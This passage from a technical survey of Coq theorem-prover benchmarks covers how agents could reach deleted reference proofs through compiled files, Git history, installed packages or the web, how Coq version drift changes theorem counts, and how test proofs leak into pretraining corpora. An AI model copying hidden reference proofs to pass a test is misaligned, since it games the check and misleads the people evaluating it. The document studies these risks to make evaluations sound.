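- **Compiled libraries.** Coq's compiled files contain proof terms, and the command `Print` displays them. If testers delete a proof from the source but leave an old compiled copy within reach, the agent can print the original proof term.
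- **Installed packages.** The test machine may have another copy of the project, either as a package or inside one, as with the part of CompCert that comes with VST.
- **Version history.** If the project folder is still a Git repository, one command can bring back the deleted proof.
- **The web.** The benchmark projects are public, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer.

Descriptions of recent agents cover these routes unevenly:

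| Agent | Later proofs in the project | Compiled libraries and packages | Version history and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocqStar | Can request any theorem with its proof by name; no order limit stated | Can run `Print` and `Search` | No tool listed |
| RAIN | Can search and read the whole project | Dependency sources only in the test on Parcas | No tool described |
| ProofCoder | Can read files only in the workspace for the current proof | Can run `Print` and `Search` | No tool listed |
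| Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, as tested against RAIN | No limit stated | No limit stated | No limit stated |

In *RocqStar*, Khramov, Kozyrev and colleagues (2025) present an agent that can list every Coq file in the project. In a separate retrieval experiment, they gave a language model the seven most relevant theorems "within the same file", with their proofs, but didn't say that these had to come before the target.

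Zhou and colleagues replace the target proof with `Admitted` and leave the rest of the project in place. RAIN's index covers lemma and theorem statements throughout the project, and the agent can read the source around any of them, including proofs that come after the target. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the indexes for every attempt, which prevents information from leaking from one attempt to the next. They report no restrictions on what the general coding agents can read.

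ProofCoder's narrow workspace contains one generated proof obligation. Afonso and colleagues took most of their test tasks from a collection without reference proofs, so those tasks had no human-written proof to find.

Strict checks on the finished proof don't solve the problem. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that wraps each generated proof in a separate module, uses that proof to prove the original statement, and rejects axioms outside an approved list. These checks catch invalid proofs and altered theorems, but a proof copied from a later file or from Git would pass.

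There is no direct evidence that any of these agents copied a forbidden proof. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, RAIN, with its small set of tools, did about as well as Codex, which suggests that access to Git or the web wasn't decisive. But both agents could read later files and solved nearly the whole sample, so the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage from wider access.

Testers can enforce the order rule by building a separate folder for each theorem. They would cut the target file off at the theorem, include only the files it imports, and compile those files from scratch. They would also remove the Git history and any installed copies of the project, and block internet access. They could keep the complete project elsewhere, only for checking the final proof. A log of the files and commands the agent used would let others confirm that the restrictions worked.

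Such a setup would be too strict for testing proof repair. When somebody changes a definition in a mature project and breaks an old proof, that proof and the later files already exist, so an agent that reads them all works under the same conditions as the maintainer.

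## Coq versions and which theorems are counted

Maintainers also have to repair proofs when Coq itself changes, and those changes affect tests of provers. A version pin is the exact Coq release and project commit (a saved revision of the project's files) on which a test runs. Version drift means changes in Coq, its libraries or a project that alter which theorems exist and which proofs Coq accepts. Because of drift, two papers can report success rates on the same benchmark but count different theorems.

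### How a new release breaks an old proof

A proof script is a program that Coq runs, so it can fail when one of its commands changes or is removed. Coq 8.12 deprecated `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, and 8.14 removed it in favor of `lia`. ASTactic can only generate tactics from a fixed grammar, in which Yang and Deng included both `omega` and `lia`. On a release without `omega`, every `omega` that ASTactic generated would fail and still count toward its limit of 300 tries per theorem.

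Other tactics remain but behave differently. For example, `auto` tries lemmas registered as hints. Since 8.18, a hint declared with the default settings works only where the declaring file has been imported. Earlier releases also applied it in files that loaded the declaring file indirectly. An `auto` step can therefore stop working in an unedited file.

Libraries also rename lemmas. Coq 8.20 renamed the standard library's lemma about the length of two joined lists from `app_length` to `length_app`. The old name still worked as a deprecated alias, so scripts that use it will work only until the alias is removed.

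Provers also depend on the software through which they send tactics to Coq and read proof states. CoqGym uses SerAPI, which turns Coq's internal data into text that other programs can read. In the forum thread *Machine learning and hammers for Coq*, a developer wrote that the metadata around SerAPI's answers appeared to have changed between Coq 8.8 and 8.12. CoqStoq uses CoqPyt, a Python client for coq-lsp, a newer tool that supports only Coq 8.15 and later. *CoqPilot, a plugin for LLM-based generation of proofs* (2024) describes a Coq editor plugin that was tested on 300 theorems under Coq 8.19 because this limit ruled out using all of CoqGym.

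### Which release each test uses

| Test or prover | Coq release |
|---|---|
| CoqGym | 8.9 |
| Proverbot9001's run on CoqGym's test projects | 8.10 to 8.12 |
| Graph2Tac | 8.11 |
| CoqStoq, with Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001 | 8.18 |

CoqGym comes with its own copies of Coq, SerAPI and the projects, which fixes their versions. The original environment still worked seven years later, when *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* set it up and compiled all 27 test projects under Coq 8.9.0. In this rerun, ASTactic proved 1,595 of the 13,137 theorems, or 12.1%, compared with the 12.2% that Yang and Deng had reported.

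However, newer provers don't run on Coq 8.9. The same study also included Proverbot9001 and PALM, which need later releases. For Proverbot9001, it used the developers' results on 11,998 theorems in a newer Coq version, and for PALM, the published results on part of CoqGym. Only 8,879 theorems, about two-thirds of the test set, had results for all six provers.

Proverbot9001's developers had dealt with the problem by running the test projects on their own infrastructure, without CoqGym's extracted data. This limited them to projects that supported Coq 8.10, 8.11 or 8.12. Proverbot9001's list of test projects gives the outcome for each:

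| Release | Note on the source | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11.0 | None | weak-up-to, dblib, disel, zfc, dep-map, chinese, huffman, angles, coq-library-undecidability, demos, coqoban, verdi-raft, fundamental-arithmetics |
| 8.11.0 | "git" | buchberger, hoare-tut, coq-procrastination, fermat4, verdi, zorns-lemma |
| 8.11.0 | "git", branch v8.9 | zchinese |
| 8.11.0 | "updated" | coquelicot |
| 8.10 | "git" | jordan-curve-theorem |
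| 8.10 | None | goedel |
| 8.10.1 | None | tree-automata |
| 8.10.2 | None | UnifySL |
| 8.12.0 | None | PolTac |
| Failed | Internal Coq error | coqrel |

A single success rate on "CoqGym" can therefore combine results from five Coq releases. The note "git" presumably means that the developers took a revision from the project's own repository. They don't give the commit, so readers can't tell from the list which theorems those eight projects contained at the time.

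### Projects that still compile

A project has to compile before it can supply test theorems. For CoqGym, Yang and Deng installed a few widely used libraries by hand, tried simple build commands on everything else, and kept what compiled. Thompson and colleagues filtered CoqGym's test projects again for CoqStoq, keeping only those that compiled under Coq 8.18.

The seven projects that passed are buchberger, PolTac, huffman, zfc, zorns-lemma, dblib and hoare-tut. Together they have 1,718 theorems in CoqStoq's benchmark. Those that dropped out include Verdi, verdi-raft and coquelicot, a library for real analysis.

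This filter favors maintained projects, since somebody usually has to update a project for it to compile nine releases later. Thompson and colleagues strengthened this bias when they added four projects from Coq-community, because they chose ones committed to long-term maintenance. But they compiled the repositories automatically, so a well-maintained project could also have failed because it needed an unusual library or build procedure.

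Testing on maintained projects makes sense if the prover's future users will work with current Coq. But it may make pretraining leakage more likely, because projects still in use probably have more forks and copies online.

It is hard to say whether the surviving projects are also easier. Proverbot9001 proved 19.8% of CoqGym's test set according to *QEDCartographer*, and 23.7% of the theorems in the seven surviving projects (407 of 1,718) according to Thompson and colleagues. PolTac accounts for the whole increase. Without it, Proverbot9001 proved 18.3% (267 of 1,459). The filter has a larger effect on how much each project counts. PolTac makes up 15% of the theorems in the surviving projects, and every prover does unusually well on it.

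CoqStoq's GitHub page gives two reasons, besides failure to compile, why individual files are also missing. Files that take more than two minutes to compile are left out, which affects four files in one of the newer projects that Thompson and colleagues tested separately. Another 49 files, from the four-color theorem project, are missing because coq-lsp failed on them, although Coq itself had compiled them. Each of those 49 files has one proof, which consists only of the tactic `CheckReducible`.

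A prover that found this tactic could have proved up to 49 more theorems, if the tactic ran within the time limit. Rango proved 212 of the project's 1,341 remaining theorems (15.8%). If it had also proved all 49, its rate would have been 261 of 1,390 (18.8%). A fault in the extraction software can change a project's score by as much as an improvement in the prover.

### How many theorems CoqGym has

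Yang and Deng counted 70,856 proofs in 123 projects. *QEDCartographer* gives 68,501 theorems in 124 projects, and so do Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Cobblestone*, a paper on a prover that splits theorems into smaller goals. Most of the disagreement comes from the test set:

| Theorems | What the number includes |
|---|---|
| 57,719 | All training and validation projects |
| 13,137 | All 27 test projects |
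| 12,161 | 26 test projects, without coq-library-undecidability |
| 10,782 | The same 26 projects, without 1,379 theorems that ASTactic's software cannot parse |

Yang and Deng's total of 70,856 is 57,719 plus 13,137, and the lower total of 68,501 is 57,719 plus 10,782. The lower total therefore leaves out both coq-library-undecidability, on which several provers hit internal Coq errors, and the theorems that the software couldn't parse. By subtraction, coq-library-undecidability should account for 976 theorems.

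Kasibatla and colleagues give a total of 68,501 theorems and a test set of 12,161, but these numbers come from different ways of counting. With 12,161 test theorems, the total would be 69,880.

The extra project seems to be in the training or validation set. *Graph Contrastive Pre-training for Effective Theorem Reasoning* (2021) divides the original 123 projects into 70 for training, 26 for validation and 27 for testing. Papers that count 124 projects have 97 for training and validation together, instead of 96, but still 57,719 theorems. The simplest explanation is that the added project has no theorems. *QEDCartographer* mentions that some CoqGym projects contain no proofs and that it counts them for completeness.

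Even "26 test projects" is ambiguous. Proverbot9001's 26 include coq-library-undecidability and leave out coqrel, while the 26 in *QEDCartographer* do the opposite.

*Passport* trained one model 20 times with the same code and data, and the runs proved 1,279 theorems on average. That is 11.9% of 10,782 theorems, but it would be 10.5% of 12,161 or 9.7% of 13,137 if the added theorems counted as failures. The choice of denominator can change the rate by more than 2 percentage points, while the best and worst of the 20 runs differed by only 0.4 points.

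*QEDCartographer* counts the 1,379 unparsed theorems as failures for the older provers, whose own evaluations left them out. This is a fair way to measure how much of the benchmark a complete system can prove, but it is misleading as a comparison of models because the older models were never run on those theorems.

Some theorem counts remain unexplained. *QEDCartographer* reports 2,445 proofs as 21.4% of the test set, which implies about 11,400 theorems. Neither that figure nor the 11,998 theorems in Proverbot9001's results matches any of the counts above. On the 13 CompCert test files, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues counted 501 theorems and *QEDCartographer* counts 507. The extra six could come from a later CompCert revision or from a different rule about what counts as a theorem.

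### Rango and Graph2Tac on different releases

Rango's 11-proof lead over Graph2Tac comes from a comparison across two Coq releases, so the provers ran on different versions of the same three projects. A theorem counted only if its statement was exactly the same in both:

| Project | Theorems in CoqStoq | Same statement in both versions | Rango proved | Graph2Tac proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolTac | 259 | 152 | 127 | 138 |
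| zfc | 207 | 207 | 75 | 59 |
| dblib | 138 | 137 | 74 | 68 |

Nearly all the theorems that failed to match are in PolTac. Removing them didn't make the project easier or harder for Rango, which proved 83.5% of the matching PolTac theorems and 83.2% of the others. There is no such check for Graph2Tac.

As Thompson and colleagues point out, a matching statement doesn't guarantee that the same proof works in both versions, because the definitions behind the statement may have changed. It doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. Suppose both versions of a project contain this lemma:

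```
Lemma size_app : forall l m : list nat,
  size (l ++ m) = size l + size m.
```

In the old version, `size` is another name for the standard library's `length`, so a prover can finish by applying `app_length`. In the new version, `size` is a separate recursive function. The lemma's statement is identical, but the direct proof now needs induction. CoqHammer could plausibly prove the old lemma but would probably fail on the new one, because it can't do induction.

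Even when a theorem's statement is the same in both versions, the material around it can change. The new version may have an extra lemma just above the theorem, or a similar proof that Rango can retrieve. A tactic such as `lia` may solve more goals on the later Coq release. Any of these changes would help the prover that runs on the new version.

The result would be uncertain even without the version problem. The two provers together proved 319 of the 496 theorems, so both proved 222, Rango alone proved 54, and Graph2Tac alone proved 43. If each of the 97 theorems that only one prover proved were equally likely to go to either, a gap of 11 or more would occur about three times in ten.

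The version limit also kept Thompson and colleagues from making a more useful comparison. They tested Rango on two projects newer than its language model, but couldn't test Graph2Tac on them because the projects don't compile under Coq 8.11. Graph2Tac has no pretrained language model, so its results would have helped show how hard the new theorems were.

### When a remembered proof is out of date

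Drift can also hide pretraining leakage, though this is inferred rather than measured. Suppose a language model has memorized a human proof from 2018 that ends in `omega`, and is tested on the same theorem under Coq 8.18. The result depends on the kind of prover.

A prover that writes one complete script and stops will fail if it repeats a remembered proof that uses `omega` and the Coq version no longer has that tactic. The result is recorded just as if the model had never seen the proof. Rango has a somewhat better chance because it may sample `lia` on a later attempt, although it doesn't use the failed attempt to guide the next one. An agent can read the error message, replace `omega`, and get credit for a proof it mostly remembered.

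If this happens often, a low score for a one-shot prover on an old project is weak evidence that the model didn't see the proofs. Part of an agent's lead over one-shot provers would also come from repairing remembered proofs. That skill is useful for maintenance, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on a new project.

A new Coq release probably breaks memorized proofs for only a minority of theorems. Most test theorems have short human proofs, and a short script like Rango's proof of `memval_inject_compose` has few steps that a new release could break, so a memorized script may still work unchanged. A model may also have seen several revisions of a popular project, including a recent one.

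Testers could look for the effect by running a one-shot prover on the old and new releases, using only theorems whose statements and underlying definitions are the same in both. If the model often relies on memory, it should do better on the release that its remembered proofs were written for. Testers could also search its failed scripts for lemma names that existed only in an old revision of the test project. Such a name would be a strong sign of recall if it wasn't in the prompt. Finding the `omega` tactic would be much weaker evidence, because many old Coq projects use it.

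### What a repeatable test has to record

To repeat a test, another team needs the Coq release, the commit of every project, a lock file with the exact version of each installed package, the list of theorems, and all the time limits. CoqStoq provides most of this. It has a file from which Coq's package manager, opam, can rebuild the software environment, and it includes the test projects as Git submodules, which point to particular commits. For each theorem, it records the project, the file, the start and end positions of the statement and proof, and a hash of the file (a short code that changes if anyone edits it).

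CoqStoq also stores its theorems in a fixed random order, so the first 500 are a random sample. Teams that can't run the full benchmark can easily test on the same 500.

Publishing the list of theorems is necessary even when everything else is pinned. CoqGym's documentation warns that extracting the data again may not give the same proofs, because a faster machine has fewer timeouts and can extract more proofs. It tells users to download the finished data set instead.

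The time limit and what it covers also need to be clear. In Yang and Deng's experiments, CoqHammer proved 17.8% of the theorems when its external solvers had 20 seconds and 24.8% when they had ten minutes. Rango's limit of ten minutes per theorem excludes the time for loading and compiling the file, which could be substantial in a large project.

A CoqStoq submission should include a description of the team's hardware, the proof found for each theorem, and the time it took. The format has no field for the time limit or the exact language model, so a team has to report those separately. Others can check the saved proofs again without running the prover, and can run them on a later Coq release to see which ones still work.

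## How public Coq proofs enter pretraining data

Language model developers usually download a large share of the public code on GitHub, filter it, and train on what is left, rather than picking Coq projects one by one. A test proof enters the training data if any copy of it passes the filters, and well-known projects have many copies.

### Copies of one proof

The human-written proof of `memval_inject_compose`, the CompCert lemma that Rango proved, is in `Memdata.v` in CompCert's GitHub repository. CompCert's website also publishes the file, including its proofs, as a documentation page. A model's pretraining data could therefore include the proof from a corpus of program code or from ordinary web pages.

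Other projects contain vendored copies of CompCert code, meaning copies placed inside their own repositories. Examples are CertiKOS's version of `Memdata.v` and VST's copy of CompCert's front end. Researchers also build modified compilers from CompCert, such as one with an enhanced memory model, and these can keep many of the original lemmas. Anyone can also fork CompCert's repository. A fork starts with the same files, so it adds no new text until its owner edits something, but the owner can remove the license file, which affects some of the filters below.

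Test collections spread the proofs further. Yang and Deng put the source code of the CoqGym projects, which include CompCert, in the same GitHub repository as their own code. Anyone who clones that repository also gets the human-written proofs from all 27 test projects. CoqStoq's Git submodules only point to its test projects, so its repository doesn't contain their files.

In June 2019, Yang and Deng also released CoqGym's extracted data as a 3.1-gigabyte download on Zenodo, an archive for research data. It has one data file for each Coq file, listing every command in the source, including the full proofs. A corpus built by cloning GitHub repositories would miss this download.

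Other people have reprocessed the same proofs. *Proverbot Scrapes*, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, contains CoqGym proofs extracted with Proverbot9001. Each row gives the goals and hypotheses at one point in a proof, the tactics so far, and the next tactic, so the last row of a proof should contain its whole script. The dataset has 1,836,339 training rows and 363,042 test rows, but its description doesn't list the projects, so it isn't clear whether it includes CompCert's lemma.

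The description labels the whole dataset with the permissive Apache-2.0 license, although the CoqGym projects have their own licenses. A corpus developer who relied on this label would accept proofs that a license filter might reject in their original repositories.

### Repository dates and licenses

The best-documented filters are those of The Stack, a public collection of source code from GitHub. It comes from BigCode, an open research project run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls The Stack and its successor the most influential resource for pretraining code models.

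Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, started from the names of repositories with public activity on GitHub between January 2015 and March 2022. They tried to clone 220.92 million repositories and succeeded with 137.36 million. CompCert and CoqGym were both public during that period, so the date limit wouldn't have excluded either.

The license rule is a bigger obstacle because The Stack keeps only files under permissive licenses, which let people copy, change and redistribute code with minimal restrictions. CompCert's main license allows only non-commercial use. Some of its files, including `Memdata.v`, are also available under a GNU copyleft license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Neither license is permissive, so the copy in CompCert's own repository should fail the rule.

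However, a copy of the same file in another repository can pass the license filter. Kocetkov and colleagues keep a file if at least one repository that contains it has a permissive license. They point out that a file can get in when a developer wrongly copies it into such a repository. For example, `Memdata.v` would get in if one person put it into a project under the MIT license, a common permissive one. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) looks for such mistakes by tracing copied files to the repository where they first appeared and comparing the licenses.

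The Stack v2 has a looser rule, which excludes files under copyleft and commercial licenses but keeps files with no detected license. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, took GitHub repositories from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, as it stood on September 6, 2023. GitHub's activity records gave no license for about 97% of the repositories, so the researchers searched these for license files and for other files that mention a license, such as READMEs. They applied each license they found to the files under the same folder.

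For an exact copy of `Memdata.v`, the two rules should work out as follows:

| Location of the copy | The Stack | The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert's own repository | Excluded | Excluded |
| A repository with a permissive license and no CompCert license file | Included | Included |
| A repository with no license | Excluded | Included |

The last row covers most of GitHub. Kocetkov and colleagues found no license in 82% of the repositories they downloaded. If a student copies some of CompCert's files into a coursework repository without the license file, the copies become eligible for The Stack v2. The license notice at the top of `Memdata.v` may not prevent this, since the procedure Lozhkov and colleagues describe checks license files and READMEs.

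When Kocetkov and colleagues had to detect a repository's license automatically, they required every license file in it to be permissive, so one copyleft project in CoqGym's bundle would exclude all the others. The Stack v2's folder-by-folder method can exclude CompCert and still keep a permissively licensed project next to it.

### Coq and Verilog share a file extension

Files in Coq and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, both end in `.v`. The first release of Kocetkov and colleagues' dataset covered 30 common languages, but not Coq. Version 1.1 covered 370 languages and classified files by extension, with `.v` listed under Coq.

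The effect shows up in *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a BigCode model trained on a selection of The Stack's languages. After near-duplicate removal, the selection has only 77 files in Verilog, compared with 60,027 in VHDL, another circuit language. Verilog is too widely used for 77 to be right, so most of its files must have been labeled as another language, presumably Coq, which comes earlier in the alphabetical list of extensions.

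The selection doesn't include Coq. If Verilog files did end up under the Coq label, it left out both languages, and StarCoder's code data probably contains little or none of CompCert. Coq proofs may also appear in other parts of its training data, such as web pages, Markdown documents and the history of code changes.

In *Llemma*, a paper on a language model for mathematics, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) write that The Stack had hardly any data or mostly the wrong kind of file for several languages, including Coq. They therefore downloaded Coq files from GitHub themselves. Their filter looks for Coq keywords such as `Theorem` and `Qed` and rejects files that contain Verilog keywords such as `endmodule` and `posedge`.

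The filter's list of forbidden words also includes `wire` and `pragma`. A Coq file about circuits could easily mention wires, and a file about C could mention pragmas, which are instructions to a C compiler. The filter might therefore drop some CompCert files and keep the rest.

The Stack v2 handles the .v extension better. Lozhkov and colleagues use a classifier based on the library GitHub uses to identify languages. GitHub recognizes Coq, so the classifier should be able to separate most Coq files from Verilog. Thompson and colleagues relied on GitHub's recognition of Coq when they collected CoqStoq.

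When a model's training data is not public, a list of its training languages that omits Coq is only weak evidence that the model saw no Coq proofs. Coq and Verilog files both use the extension `.v`, so if the developers sorted files by extension, some of the proofs could be in the data under "Verilog".

### Removing duplicates

Corpus developers remove repeated files because repetition makes models worse. The repositories that Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded contained 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were distinct. After removing exact copies, they split each file into words and estimated the share of the distinct words in two files that occurs in both, known as the Jaccard similarity. They treated two files as near-duplicates if this share was above 0.85. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 38.6% of the files in the permissively licensed part. The developers of StarCoder compared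 sequences of five words and used a threshold of 0.7.

Near-duplicate removal reduces the number of copies but normally keeps one from each group of similar files. If ten copies of `Memdata.v` passed the other filters, nine almost identical and one largely rewritten for a different memory model, about two would remain, and the proof of `memval_inject_compose` would still be in the corpus.

Fewer copies of a proof in the training data should make the model less likely to recite it. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) cites earlier findings that models are more likely to reproduce text that appears several times in their training data. But removing duplicate files doesn't catch every repetition. A dataset like *Proverbot Scrapes* contains the same tactics as `Memdata.v`, but in such a different layout that comparing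 whole files would be unlikely to connect the two.

The surviving copy may also be old. If it comes from a project that copied CompCert years ago, the model learns a proof that may need changes before it works in the version under test.

### What developers have published about Coq

AlgebraicStack has the clearest documentation. It is the code part of Proof-Pile-2, the corpus Azerbayev and colleagues used to train Llemma. It contains 281.9 million tokens of Coq, which is about 2.6% of its total and almost the same as the amount of Lean, another proof assistant.

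| Data | Date limit | License rule | Published information on Coq |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Repositories active by March 2022 | Permissive only | `.v` files included from version 1.1 |
| StarCoder's selection | Same as The Stack | Same as The Stack | Not among the selected languages |
| The Stack v2 | September 6, 2023 | Permissive or no license found | 619 languages; not in the size table for 32 popular ones |
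| AlgebraicStack | April 1, 2023 | None described for the Coq files | 281.9 million tokens |

To keep test theorems out of AlgebraicStack, Azerbayev and colleagues removed Lean theorems that share a name with one in the validation or test set of LeanDojo, a collection of Lean proofs. They also removed more than 10,000 theorems from a set of extracted Isabelle proofs because of name matches with a test set of about 3,600. They describe no such step for Coq, and nothing else in their account would keep out CompCert or CoqGym's test projects as a whole, so AlgebraicStack very likely contains much of both.

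Less is known about the training data of DeepSeek-Coder, the model on which Rango is based. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), a paper on its successor, reports that the first version was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code in more than 80 programming languages. Lozhkov and colleagues note that the first version's developers released its weights but not its training data. Nobody outside DeepSeek can therefore check whether the data included `Memdata.v`.

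Lozhkov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI and Google gave no details of how they developed their closed models GPT-4 and Gemini. The companies behind the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which also run on closed models, have not published a training corpus that outsiders can search for Coq proofs. They also have not disclosed which repositories they used, how they treated licenses and duplicates, or whether they removed Coq test sets.

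### Available, included, and reflected in the score

A warning about pretraining leakage can mean that a proof was publicly available before the model's training, that the training data included it, or that including it raised the model's test score. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | CompCert | CoqGym's test projects |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs were available | Established by CompCert's public source and by CoqGym's 2019 release | Established by CoqGym's repository and data download |
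| A particular corpus included them | Very likely for AlgebraicStack; unknown for DeepSeek-Coder and closed models | Same |
| Their inclusion raised a prover's score | Not established | Not established |

When Thompson and colleagues warn that Rango's language model may have seen the benchmark projects, they rely only on the first claim.

Showing that a Coq proof was in a model's training data would not establish how much it affected the model's score. *CODECLEANER* (2024), a toolkit for reducing contamination in tests of code models, measures overlap with the training data separately from the model's familiarity with a text, because a model may not have mastered everything it trained on. In Coq, for example, ASTactic did poorly on CompCert theorems that were probably in its training set.

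The effect of leakage on Python programming tests can be large or small. Kocetkov and colleagues found problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, in their training data. They removed the affected files and trained again. The share of tasks that the model solved within 100 attempts fell from 37.0% to 36.0% with permissively licensed data and rose from 44.0% to 45.5% with data under all licenses. They suggest that a 350-million-parameter model is unlikely to memorize its training data and that few files were affected.

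Riddell and colleagues found a much stronger association in a larger model, the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoderBase. They compared its training data with MBPP, another set of Python problems. The model solved 72% of the problems in the tenth whose solutions were most similar to that data, and 22% in the tenth whose solutions were least similar.

Common problems might be easier, so Riddell and colleagues also looked at models trained on a different corpus, which contained far fewer of the MBPP solutions. Those models generally did worse on the problems that StarCoderBase had seen than on the rest. The seen problems were therefore probably not easier, so leakage more convincingly explains at least part of StarCoderBase's advantage on them. A similar comparison for Coq would need a searchable corpus and a prover whose language model was trained on it.

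Rango's model has 1.3 billion parameters, between the two sizes in these experiments, so its size is a poor guide to how much it could recall from CompCert.

### Searching an open corpus

Anyone can check whether a public corpus contains a particular test proof. A good example is `memval_inject_incr`, the CompCert lemma whose proof Rango retrieved while working on `memval_inject_compose`. Thompson and colleagues print the human version, in which the two memory contents are `v1` and `v2`. In an edited copy, they might be `a` and `b`:

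```
Lemma memval_inject_incr: forall f g a b,
  memval_inject f a b -> inject_incr f g ->
  memval_inject g a b.
Proof.
  intros. inv H; econstructor.
  eapply val_inject_incr; eauto.
Qed.
```

The simplest search is for the exact text of CompCert's version, after replacing every line break and run of spaces with a single space. The lemma's name is the best place to start, because it is unusual enough that most matches will come from CompCert or something based on it. The statement and the proof need separate searches, because a corpus may contain the statement with a different proof.

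The Stack v2 also allows a quicker check for whole files, because Lozhkov and colleagues published the Software Heritage identifiers of its source files, which are computed from the files' contents. A tester can compute the identifier of `Memdata.v` for every revision in CompCert's history and look for each one in the list. This check misses any copy that differs by even one character.

A search for overlapping word sequences tolerates small changes. The tester counts how many of the text's runs of, say, ten consecutive words occur in the corpus. The lemma and its proof have 27 words, excluding punctuation, and therefore 18 such runs. The script between `Proof` and `Qed` has only seven words, so a ten-word search has to include the statement. Many other Coq proofs are just as short.

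Renaming variables defeats this search. In the edited copy above, the longest unchanged sequence is the nine words from `Proof` to `Qed`, so none of the 18 runs match. The search would find no overlap in a corpus with only this copy, even though the corpus would contain the entire proof.

Searching by characters has a similar weakness. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a system for exact searches of very large text collections, checks test items in 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word. The score for an item is the share of its pieces that occur somewhere in the corpus:

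$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{number of pieces}}$$

An item counts as clean if its score is below 20%, suspicious if it is from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or above. Written on one line, `memval_inject_incr` has 24 pieces, four of which would match the renamed copy. Its score would be 17%, so it would count as clean.

One of the two ways to find renamed copies is to allow for differences in spelling. Riddell and colleagues slide a window over the training data and count the single-character edits that separate each passage from the test solution. Twelve edits in 182 characters are enough to turn the original lemma into the renamed one, so the two versions would look very similar.

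The other is to remove the names before comparing. A program can replace the variables of each statement with numbered ones, in order of appearance:

```
forall x1 x2 x3 x4,
  memval_inject x1 x3 x4 -> inject_incr x1 x2 ->
  memval_inject x2 x3 x4
```

The original and the renamed copy both produce this text, so an exact search can match them. For Python, Riddell and colleagues use a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees and ignores variable names. Coq is harder to parse because projects can define their own notation, but consistently renaming the variables in a simple statement like this one doesn't require full parsing.

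These methods take much more computing than an exact search. Riddell and colleagues estimated that one full search of The Stack's Python files for MBPP would take 520,000 hours of processor time, so they used edit distance to select the 500 closest passages for each solution and compared syntax trees only for those. In Coq, searching for rare names such as `inject_incr` could produce the shortlist with far less computing.

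A looser search also finds more accidental matches. *VeriContest* (2026), a test of verified programming in Rust, reports how much of each solution occurs in The Stack's 2.66 million Rust files. Eleven programs, or 1.1%, had more than 80% overlap, and all were short standard solutions that different people could easily write the same way. Short Coq scripts such as `intros. inv H; econstructor` can also match by accident. A tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same search on proofs from a project that began after the corpus was collected.

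The *VeriContest* search uses ten-word sequences and covers specifications and proofs as well as programs, so this method has already been used to look for machine-checked proofs. CompCert's proofs had been on the web for years before anyone collected the corpora described here, so a similar search for them could well find matches.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent search for Coq proofs. Even large studies of leakage tend to cover more popular languages. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), for example, checks 83 software engineering benchmarks for leakage, but only against the Python, Java, C and C++ parts of StarCoder's data.

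A search for benchmark proofs in pretraining data would naturally start with AlgebraicStack. Its Coq part is probably about a gigabyte of text, small enough for an ordinary computer to search for every theorem in CoqStoq's benchmark. Matches would establish that Llemma's training data included those proofs. For DeepSeek-Coder, matches would show only that the proofs can pass one team's filters. The absence of a match would be even weaker evidence, because DeepSeek may have collected different repositories and filtered them differently.

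## Testing on projects newer than the model

When testers can't search a model's training data, they usually try to rule out leakage by date. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no data entered its training. If a Coq project first appeared after the model's cutoff, the model can't have memorized its proofs. The success rate on such a project directly estimates how well a prover does on proofs that weren't in its language model's training data.

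Testers also compare a prover's scores on new and old projects. They take lower scores on the new projects as a sign that memorization raised the scores on the old ones. This inference needs more assumptions than the direct estimate, because the projects also differ in ways other than age.

### Dates, cutoffs and difficulty

The date has to apply to the proofs. A first commit shows when somebody started a repository, but the code in it may have been public for years before that.

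These tests also depend on the model's stated training cutoff being correct. Kasibatla and colleagues tested their prover, Cobblestone, with GPT-4, whose publicly stated cutoff is September 2021. One of their test projects, a verified graph-coloring algorithm called coq-wigderson, had its first commit in March 2022. However, the name of the model version they used, gpt-4-0613, refers to June 2023. GPT-4 could therefore have seen coq-wigderson if OpenAI's stated cutoff is wrong or if later training used newer code.

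The other two new projects, Coq-BB5 and PnVRocqLib, don't have this problem because their first commits were in April and August 2024, after gpt-4-0613 was released. A model's release date is a safer limit on its training data than its stated cutoff, as long as the company doesn't later change the weights under the same name.

A prover's developers can also train it on more data after pretraining. Rango uses the language model DeepSeek-Coder, whose paper dates from January 2024, and its developers fine-tuned the model on CoqStoq, whose repositories date from November 2023. A test project for Rango therefore has to be newer than both the pretraining data and CoqStoq.

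A comparison between old and new projects assumes that they are equally hard. Nobody can guarantee this, so testers need a prover without language-model pretraining as a control. If the control's success rate also falls on the new projects, those projects are probably harder.

### Older code in newer projects

Coq-BB5 proves that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can take at most 47,176,870 steps before halting. Part of the proof is older than the Coq-BB5 repository. According to mxdys's *Coq-BB5*, the project includes a partial copy of busycoq, an earlier library by another author. bbchallenge's *Coq-BB5* page lists twelve individual Turing machines whose proofs come from that library. The busycoq repository dates from July 26, 2023, nine months before Coq-BB5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Busy Beaver deciders backed by Coq proof*.

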